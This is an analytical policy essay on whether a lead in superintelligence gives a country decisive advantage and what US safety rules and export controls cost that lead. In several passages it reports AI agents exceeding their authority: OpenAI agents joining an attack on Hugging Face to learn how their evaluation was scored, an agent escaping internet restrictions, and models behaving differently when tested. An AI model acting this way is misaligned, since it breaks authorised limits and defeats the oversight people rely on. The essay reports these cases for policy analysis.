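AI could quickly improve the search for submarines by combining faint traces of sound, magnetism and disturbed water that human analysts would miss, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor recorded. The attacker would therefore need far more sensors at sea, which would take longer to put in place and which its rival might notice. Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how many would be needed. The rival could also use AI to design quieter submarines and better decoys. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might make some nuclear forces harder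 to destroy.

Missile defence has to be nearly perfect too. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities. Firing more interceptors at each missile helps if their failures are independent. Ten interceptors that each have a 50% chance of success would then miss only about one missile in a thousand, but if all ten follow the same decoy, they protect no better than one.

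Rendall and colleagues repeat the suggestion that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas speculating about how humans could defeat them, which makes any such reasoning look fragile. They also criticise Fearon for discounting superintelligence because it is hard to imagine. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make a disarming strike likely. Before risking its cities on one, a government would need better evidence than the fact that nobody can rule it out.

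Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every kind of domination, however. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but not to recover lost export markets or punish each theft of data. A superior rival might therefore win over the country's allies, hack its companies and take its customers without giving it a reason to launch. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Superintelligence could give its owner great influence over much of the world without giving it a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition means dominance over every state.

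The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest historical comparison. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, blockading Berlin or building a bomb of its own. American leaders had few bombs at first, and they were unwilling to start another war to protect the monopoly. Superintelligence might be far more useful than those early bombs, but the country that had it would still need to be willing to use it to dominate others.

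Even a false belief that a disarming strike is possible could be dangerous. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. A government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack before its rival was ready. It might also let computers decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system could partly do. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more open development might make war less likely. But a race gives governments good reasons to hide their progress, which makes that openness hard to achieve.

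### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival can also keep the leader from gaining dominance by delaying its project, which may be much easier than catching up. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, built a strategy around this possibility. They argue that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project that could threaten its survival, rather than wait or trust assurances of peaceful use. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to be the only one with superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

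The threats escalate from spying on the project to covertly interfering with training, then openly attacking data centres with cyberweapons, and finally bombing them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables the project beforehand, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur therefore needs a vulnerable target, but doesn't need to identify an attacker or keep a force in reserve. Current AI projects are vulnerable because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the projects depend on fragile chip supply chains.

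**Observability.** A state can't sabotage a project that it doesn't know about. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether it is being used to serve customers or to design a more advanced AI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and Jason Ross Arnold fears that a sudden advance could take rivals by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers exist in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is correct, but it doesn't show that MAIM avoids them. They also propose location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which would help provided that rivals agreed to inspections while they still distrusted each other.

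**Red lines.** Critics say MAIM has no clear point at which sabotage becomes justified. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without humans. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that going from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits. They also think some ambiguity is useful, since American generals have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid without saying exactly what would trigger a nuclear response.

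Ambiguity works less well when the forbidden activity looks normal. An attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognise, but AI companies are automating research gradually and for commercial reasons, so no single day will mark when they cross the line. The case for dominance also depends on how quickly superintelligence would emerge from automated research, which is disputed. If it takes years, rivals have time for sabotage. If it takes only days, sabotage may come too late, but the leader's government would also have almost no time to take control of the system.

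**Escalation.** Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence, because the bid for total dominance is itself coercive. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a seemingly harmless activity, and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But they think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could lead a government to risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, they also expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous.

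Stronger protection against theft helps a country keep its lead, but it also blocks milder sabotage, which could make escalation worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that missile strikes might then be a desperate rival's only remaining option. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly want states to avoid protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as a major escalation. Governments would struggle to follow that advice while guarding against theft, because many of the same defences stop both theft and sabotage.

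Rehman and Abecassis also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. At worst, sabotage stops a project, and a government that obeys the threat has to stop anyway, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might continue, but say that it would have to divert money from research to protection and would reveal its hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument holds for dominance, because successful sabotage denies a country its monopoly even if the threat did not deter it from trying. For example, a country with a six-month lead loses it if sabotage delays its project by six months.

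MAIM is more convincing as a prediction of what rivals might do than as a stable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to be temporary at best, because better algorithms and training spread across many sites will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. It also requires every major government to understand the danger and the threat in roughly the same way. For some years, though, a rival that can't build superintelligence may be able to disrupt another country's attempt to build it.

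### Whether racing still pays

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite theft and sabotage to challenge the main reason for racing. They think a decisive advantage may depend on the size of a country's lead, whereas many people imagine that some level of AI would give its owner that advantage over anyone one level behind. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft keeps the gap small because AI companies are generally thought to have reached only the second or third of RAND's five security levels, and they cannot reach the top two with a few months of quick fixes. Sabotage, or even the threat of it, also keeps the gap small by slowing the leader.

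The two arguments do not rule out a large gap. Stealing the weights would end a monopoly on the technology, but a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, and the leader would keep improving the original. AI might also help companies defend themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of their considerations conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits only "modestly".

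On their scale, the value of racing alone falls modestly, from 4 to 3, but this removes its advantage over mutual restraint, because a country also gets 3 if nobody races. A fall to 3.5 would also be modest, but racing alone would still look better. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but their conclusion depends on this one being 3.

Expected values show more clearly how much their argument achieves. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of dominance by Δp and the chance of a catastrophe by Δq. If dominance is worth B and a catastrophe costs C, racing pays when

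Δp × B > Δq × C.

Suppose racing adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of building superintelligence first. The five remaining steps to dominance are government control, conversion, speed, nuclear deterrence and control of the system. If each has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the country completes all five 17% of the time, so racing raises its chance of dominance by only 5 percentage points.

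| Cost of a catastrophe | Extra risk worth taking if being first guarantees dominance | Extra risk worth taking if the five steps are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the value of dominance | 30 points | 5 points |
| Ten times the value of dominance | 3 points | 0.5 points |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much doubts about each step can weaken the case for racing. With those doubts included, the country should accept only about a sixth of the extra risk it would have accepted without them. The doubts don't make the value of racing negative, so someone who thinks racing adds almost no danger can still favour it.

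If theft, sabotage and nuclear weapons would make it hard for the United States to turn a lead into dominance, they would make it hard for China too, unless China has much better security or easier control of its companies. This weakens the case for racing even if, as advocates will answer, their main aim is to stop China from dominating. Losing the race would then harm the United States, but the harm might not be permanent.

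In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues, who include both philosophers, focus on three dangers of racing: the racing country could lose to its rival, the race could cause a war, and humans could lose control of the superintelligence. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third would affect every country, whoever wins, and it means that building superintelligence first benefits a country only if that country can direct it.

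Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Amadori and colleagues quote the deal he had in mind, in which China would accept limits on its AI in return for peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would neither attack while it was losing nor resist afterwards. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, but they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

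These papers refute the simple argument that a country should race because the first to build superintelligence will rule the others, but they don't show that a country should never race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, though they consider that certainty unrealistic. Their arguments also don't apply to every attempt to stay ahead, since a country can protect its models and keep its advantage in chips without cutting back on safety.

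### Why a country that loses control has not won

A superintelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage only to those who can direct it. If the first one pursues goals that nobody chose and its makers cannot correct or stop it, their country does not win by building it first. That country may even be harmed first, since the system would be running in its data centres and connected to its networks.

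Ordinary training can give AI systems the wrong goals. Developers reward behaviour that looks right, but they can't see why a system behaves that way. Many different goals produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently in new conditions. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system might resist being switched off even without hostility towards humans. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

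There is reason for optimism about safety, because stronger models give safety researchers better systems to study and can do some of the research themselves. A country might also get much of the benefit from systems it deliberately kept limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing undermines safety research. In their simple model, AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its developers know how to manage. Tests can warn that a system is about to pass that level, but the warning is useless if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation before the next one replaces it.

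An intelligence explosion makes AI systems harder to control just when it makes a lead most valuable. The faster the systems improve one another, the further ahead the leading country gets and the less of their work its people can check. Its government might not know whether it had control. Some current models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a system could pass every test and still disobey later, when more depended on it. A law that forced a developer to stop after a bad test result could therefore help its country win, because it would protect the control that any victory depends on.

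METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Their main purpose was apparently to work out how their cybersecurity evaluation was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the METR and OpenAI reports, and another from UK AISI, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. The incidents show that a leading developer could not reliably keep even today's systems within their authorised limits. They don't show that these systems want power or that nobody could control a superintelligence, and people still discovered and stopped the agents.

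## What safety rules cost the country that adopts them

Safety rules can help a country keep control of the AI it builds, but they also take time, money and staff from its developers. Most American rules in force or about to take effect require companies to publish and report information. These rules probably shorten the country's lead by days or weeks, while a long halt to training could erase it.

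### The arithmetic of a lead

If a rule slows the leader by a fraction x for T months while its rival continues at its old pace, the leader loses x × T months of its lead.

| Effect of the rule | Months of lead lost |
|---|---|
| 2% slower for two years | 0.5 |
| 5% slower for two years | 1.2 |
| 10% slower for two years | 2.4 |
| 30% slower for two years | 7.2 |
| Complete halt for six months | 6 |

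The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to nine months, so safety rules that slowed American developers by 5% would still leave the United States ahead after two years. A 30% slowdown over the same period, or a six-month halt, would erase a four-month lead and most of a nine-month one. A six-month lead would disappear in two years with a 25% slowdown, or in ten years with a 5% slowdown.

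A rule's effect also depends on whether it delays each model's release or slows the research. Two weeks of compulsory tests before release make every model two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow if researchers start on the next model during the tests. A rule that takes up a twentieth of the researchers' time slows every model they build, and the delay grows for as long as the rule lasts.

Chinese developers learn from American methods and train on American models' outputs, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. The formula leaves this out by treating the rival's pace as independent of the leader's. If a share c of the rival's progress depends on the leader's new work, the loss falls to x × T × (1 − c). With c at one half, the loss from the 30% slowdown over two years is 3.6 months instead of 7.2. Nobody has measured c, and the rival wouldn't slow down immediately, because a rival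 six months behind still has six months of the leader's earlier work to copy. If the leader halted for six months, the rival could draw level before it ran out of new material.

A delay shrinks a country's lead much more if AI research is about to become automated. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, a three-month delay just before the threshold halved a five-year lead.

### Which rules slow a developer, and how

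Disclosure rules slow a developer least, because nobody has to wait for permission. Three states have passed such rules for frontier models. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days |
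| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with registration and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; a few duties start in January 2027 and most in January 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill in the House of Representatives | National standards for disclosure, audits and incident reports |
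| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The duties in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, are light, and a large developer can keep training models while it meets them. It must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to them and protects unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report, which can be part of the technical document it would publish anyway. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

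SB 53 also makes a developer follow its own framework. If a company promises to stop training after a certain test result, continuing would break the law. But the company chooses what to promise and can change those promises, as long as it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Each fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face the full duties.

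New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state has opened its registration portal, and in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

Audits take more of a developer's time than reports because outsiders need to question staff and inspect systems. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors to check their compliance and publish a redacted summary (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). The law's other main duties start at the same time (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*), so it has cost developers almost nothing yet. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objects that the audits would rest on "highly subjective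 determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

A federal law might go further than the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill uses the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A broader draft that the two published in June would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor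 vote in December.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. She will have a friendlier Congress in January, because the Democrats won both houses in the midterms.

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord adds promises but no legal duties, so nobody can take a company to court for breaking it.

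A licence requirement lets officials stop a project, so how much it sets the country back depends mainly on how quickly they decide. None of the laws in the table requires a licence before training or release. The federal government came close to requiring one in June 2026, when it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models. Reuters reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that Sam Altman said at the time that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

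Liability rules let victims sue for harm. The cost to developers is hard to predict because they would not know what courts expected of them until judges had decided some cases. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to add AI liability rules and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

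Limits on data centres would slow research by reducing compute. They have become more likely since November, when more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.6, so 10% less compute would slow progress by about 6%. Over two years, that would shorten the country's lead by about a month and a half. The model describes automated research, so this is only a rough guide to the present. A limit in only one state might simply move construction to another.

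Of the measures here, only a moratorium can eliminate a typical lead within months. It also has the fewest supporters as a national policy. Even Pause AI, a campaign group that wants to stop frontier development, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

### An estimate of 1 to 2%

The writer Scott Alexander considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that safety rules would reduce the United States' advantage by perhaps 1 to 2%.

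He began with the cost of testing. He estimated that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research, a similar non-profit, about $15 million. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work and that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People he asked at AI laboratories suggested 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added another 1% for the outside audits and chip-location checks he expected to be required next. By his figures, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. After the combined 2% cost, it could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

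Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, 2% higher costs shorten it by

log 1.02 ÷ log 10 = 0.9%,

or three to six days. The table applies the same formula to a lead of six months, which is closer to the measured gap.

| Extra cost of a training run | Compute advantage | Loss from a six-month lead |
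|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 2 days |
| 20% | 8.3 to 1 | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 8 weeks |

His conclusion therefore holds even if the true costs are ten times his estimate. The loss would matter much only if training costs roughly doubled, and no disclosure or audit law raises them by anywhere near that much.

But the estimate treats the burden as a financial cost, while the people he asked thought delay was a large part of it. A company can't always make up for lost time by buying more chips. If the 2% means slower research rather than higher spending, the country loses about a week of its lead every year, which is still small but adds up.

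The result also depends on a huge training budget. The same $25 million would add 2.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and it would be 5% of yearly revenue for a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold. Such a company is unlikely to hold the national lead, but it might otherwise have overtaken the companies that do.

Alexander compares these losses with the effect of selling advanced chips to China, which he says could cut the American compute advantage to about two to one. By the formula above, that would erase 70% of the lead, about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. He finds it hard to take seriously the officials who oppose safety rules because of China but support the chip sales. The exact ratio depends on his figures, but no plausible correction to them would make the loss from safety rules the larger one.

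### How small costs could add up

Even if all these numbers are right, the effects of further rules could add up. If legislators passed ten rules that each slowed American developers by 1%, a six-month lead would be gone in five years. Alexander expected audits to be among the next demands, and Illinois made them compulsory in July 2026. New York's governor is now considering kill switches to isolate or shut down a model that had escaped control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* also cites projections that about 30 models will cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

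Differences between state laws add to the work of compliance. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the country to fall behind China. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California and New York already set different deadlines for incident reports, and Illinois requires audits. Complying with fifty sets of rules could be expensive, especially if each state required its own audit.

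So far there are three laws, and their main duties differ but don't conflict. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. OpenAI has written a single governance framework to match all three laws, according to Mondaq. California can also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Most of the duplicated work probably falls on lawyers and compliance staff rather than on the people who train models.

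Congress could remove the duplication by overriding state law, which is called federal preemption. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this "a generational mistake" because states have acted while Congress stalled. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which would keep stricter protections but leave developers with several regulators.

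Laws about the use of AI may hurt a country's competitiveness more than laws about frontier models. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions to check every year for discrimination. He fears that small organisations would avoid AI altogether, which would slow adoption in the United States, an area where China is strong. These laws are about fairness, so their drawbacks are not an argument against rules on superintelligence, but both kinds of law add to the total burden of regulation.

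The companies' behaviour suggests that the existing safety laws cost them little to follow. Anthropic supported the Illinois law and OpenAI endorsed it. In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, for example by requiring developers to monitor models in training for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, but the revenue threshold exempts most small developers from the heaviest duties. OpenAI was also under pressure after its models broke into Hugging Face, so it may have made the request more to protect its reputation than because compliance costs little.

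Progress at the frontier offers little further evidence. Epoch finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a period that includes the first eight months of SB 53. A 1% slowdown would lower that rate by about 0.14 points, far too little to notice.

### Whether fewer rules make a country safer

The law professor Gilad Abiri objects to treating safety and national security as opposites. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says this belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure, and he rejects all three assumptions.

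As evidence that leads are short, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures compare scores, but measurements in months also show a short lead. On innovation, he says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies find good governance frameworks streamline their work. He also cites a research review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That research makes it less likely that modest AI rules would greatly reduce competitiveness, but because it covers whole industries over many years, it can't show how a three-month delay would affect a six-month lead.

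Abiri is more convincing about security. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later to help small groups acquire biological weapons, and eventually to lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. A country suffers most of these harms even if it leads the race. An American model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans even if China is far behind. American rules would reduce only part of the danger, though, since attackers could use open-weight models from abroad.

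An accident could also cost the country its lead. Alexander points out that governments overreact after catastrophes, so mild rules now might prevent much harsher ones later. Suppose a serious accident would lead Washington to halt AI development for six months, and that a rule halves the chance of such an accident but slows developers by 1%. The slowdown costs 0.12 months of lead a year. If the yearly chance of the accident is p, the rule saves an average of

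6 × p ÷ 2 = 3p months a year.

The rule therefore protects more of the lead than it uses up whenever p is above 4%. Nobody knows the value of p, or whether any existing law would halve it. But a government that cared only about winning could still have good reason to adopt an effective safety rule that used up little of its lead.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work several times in 2026, twice because of the government and otherwise by choice.

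| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Customer access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 12 June to 1 July |
| Full public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A delay after a limited release in June |
| Some training of OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
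| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| Other training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | From late September, with no end date announced |

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government imposed the control after Amazon found what officials considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models had similar weaknesses. Its customers lost access for less than three weeks, and some approved American organisations got Mythos back on 26 June. The order interrupted sales more than research, although it stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Chinese developers who wanted to distil the models also lost access, so the order may have protected a little of the American lead.

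The later pauses went further because they stopped training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, which affected reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company stopped much more of its work. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

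The pauses had no visible effect on the American lead over China, and the estimate of the lead that Ahmed cited in November was close to the long-run average. Even if all American progress had stopped for two weeks in August, the lead would have shrunk by only half a month, and estimates of it differ by several months. The pauses could therefore have shrunk the lead as much as expected without anyone detecting it.

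The pauses are also a poor guide to how much a moratorium would hurt the country's position. The American lead is the lead of whichever company is ahead, and the others kept working during the pauses. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broadest pause began. A legal halt would stop all of them at once. A developer can stop training for a few weeks without obvious harm to the country's position, but that is weak evidence about a six-month halt.

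### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Amodei wants American developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

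In this plan, export controls protect a country's lead, and the country can use some of that lead to pause or slow development. If it leads by L months and wants to stay at least m months ahead, it can give up L − m months. With a six-month lead and a two-month reserve, American developers could stop for four months or work 20% more slowly for 20 months. The slower pace might be more useful for safety, because researchers would still have new systems to study.

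The plan depends on knowing the size of the lead. If a country keeps two months in reserve, it can give up seven months of a nine-month lead but only two months of a four-month lead. Current measurements can't reliably distinguish between leads of those sizes, and nobody outside China knows what its developers are holding back. A careful government would therefore give up less of its lead than the average estimate allows.

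Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds frontier models, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he gave Meta's own delay as an example. His position is reasonable if each company can recognize the dangers of its own models and will act on them, but weaker if a company that slows down loses customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wants coordination. However, an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law unless the government approved it, and it would also protect the companies already ahead.

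Johnson and Cruz make the opposite objection, that the country can't spare any of its lead. Qian doubts that Americans will ever feel safe enough to slow down. Rendall and colleagues' criticism of Aschenbrenner's similar plan also applies here. A government that has built up a lead may keep racing, and export controls don't require it to use the time for safety. Congress could address this by writing the slowdown into law in advance, for example by requiring developers to stop when a model fails a specified test.

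### Whether developers would move abroad

AI companies sometimes threaten to leave places with strict rules. Abiri cites Altman's 2023 suggestion that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its AI law became too burdensome. The EU passed the law, and OpenAI still sells its products there.

Moving abroad would not free a developer from the American state laws. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever it has its headquarters. Mondaq interprets the California, New York and Illinois laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A company that moved to Canada or the Gulf would still have to comply or give up its customers in the three states, which lawmakers put at roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News. Moving to Europe would not avoid regulation either, since some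 EU duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Rules that apply to the place where training happens give companies a stronger reason to move. If a country imposed a moratorium, banned new data centres or required a licence for training, a company could do the restricted work abroad and perhaps still sell the result at home. But it would need chips, electricity and a new data centre, which takes years to build, so a six-month halt would end long before the company could move. A permanent ban would leave enough time, and countries with cheap energy and plenty of capital would have good reason to invite the developers. The US government could discourage such moves by blocking chip exports or banning the sale of models trained abroad.

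Researchers can move more easily than data centres. A strict law might drive some of them away, particularly if it stopped the work they wanted to do, while others might prefer a country that took the dangers seriously. The June order shows that a badly designed rule could do more damage than a strict one. It cut foreign employees off from their own company's best models, in an industry that depends heavily on researchers from abroad. It lasted less than three weeks, but a permanent version would give those researchers a good reason to work elsewhere.

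## How far US law reaches foreign developers

A rule that slows American developers reduces the US lead by less if American law can also slow developers in China. The US government has no authority over a training run in Beijing, but it can make the chips for that run scarce and expensive, and has tried to since October 2022.

### What a state can bind

A country can bind anyone on its territory, and its own citizens and companies abroad. It can also set terms for access to its market, which is how the AI laws of California and New York reach foreign developers with users there. More importantly for this question, the United States also claims that its export law applies to American goods and technology anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers that law.

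The basic tool is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled goods, software and technology, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence. This requirement also covers resales. A Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to a Chinese company needs an American licence, even though no American takes part in the deal.

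The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to goods made entirely abroad. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes the chip with American machines and software, so American law treats it as a direct product of American technology, and TSMC may need a licence to deliver it. The chip stays under American jurisdiction even after another company builds it into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government uses similar rules to control chipmaking machines made by companies in allied countries.

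Export law also restricts "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies), who need permission to support advanced chip production in China even if no American goods are involved. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that when BIS revised these limits in 2023, it tried not to stop Americans from working for companies in closely allied countries.

Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled items to foreign companies named on the Entity List, and BIS often refuses. Until September 2025, a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS hadn't named. BIS then extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but after trade talks with China it suspended the change until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

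The newest tool, which BIS introduced in November 2026, restricts the rental of chips in foreign data centres.

None of these tools lets the US government forbid a Chinese company from training a model. A company that trains one in China, with Chinese staff and lawfully obtained chips, breaks no American export rule. If the chips were smuggled, using them may violate American law, but American officials can't inspect the data centre or collect a fine in Beijing. They can, however, cut the company off from foreign suppliers or bar it from the American market.

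The Biden administration came closest to regulating foreign models in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that this covered some models produced abroad with American-controlled chips. The rule restricted where the weights could go but left foreign companies free to train models. BIS never enforced the rule and has repealed it.

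### From the first controls to the H200 sales

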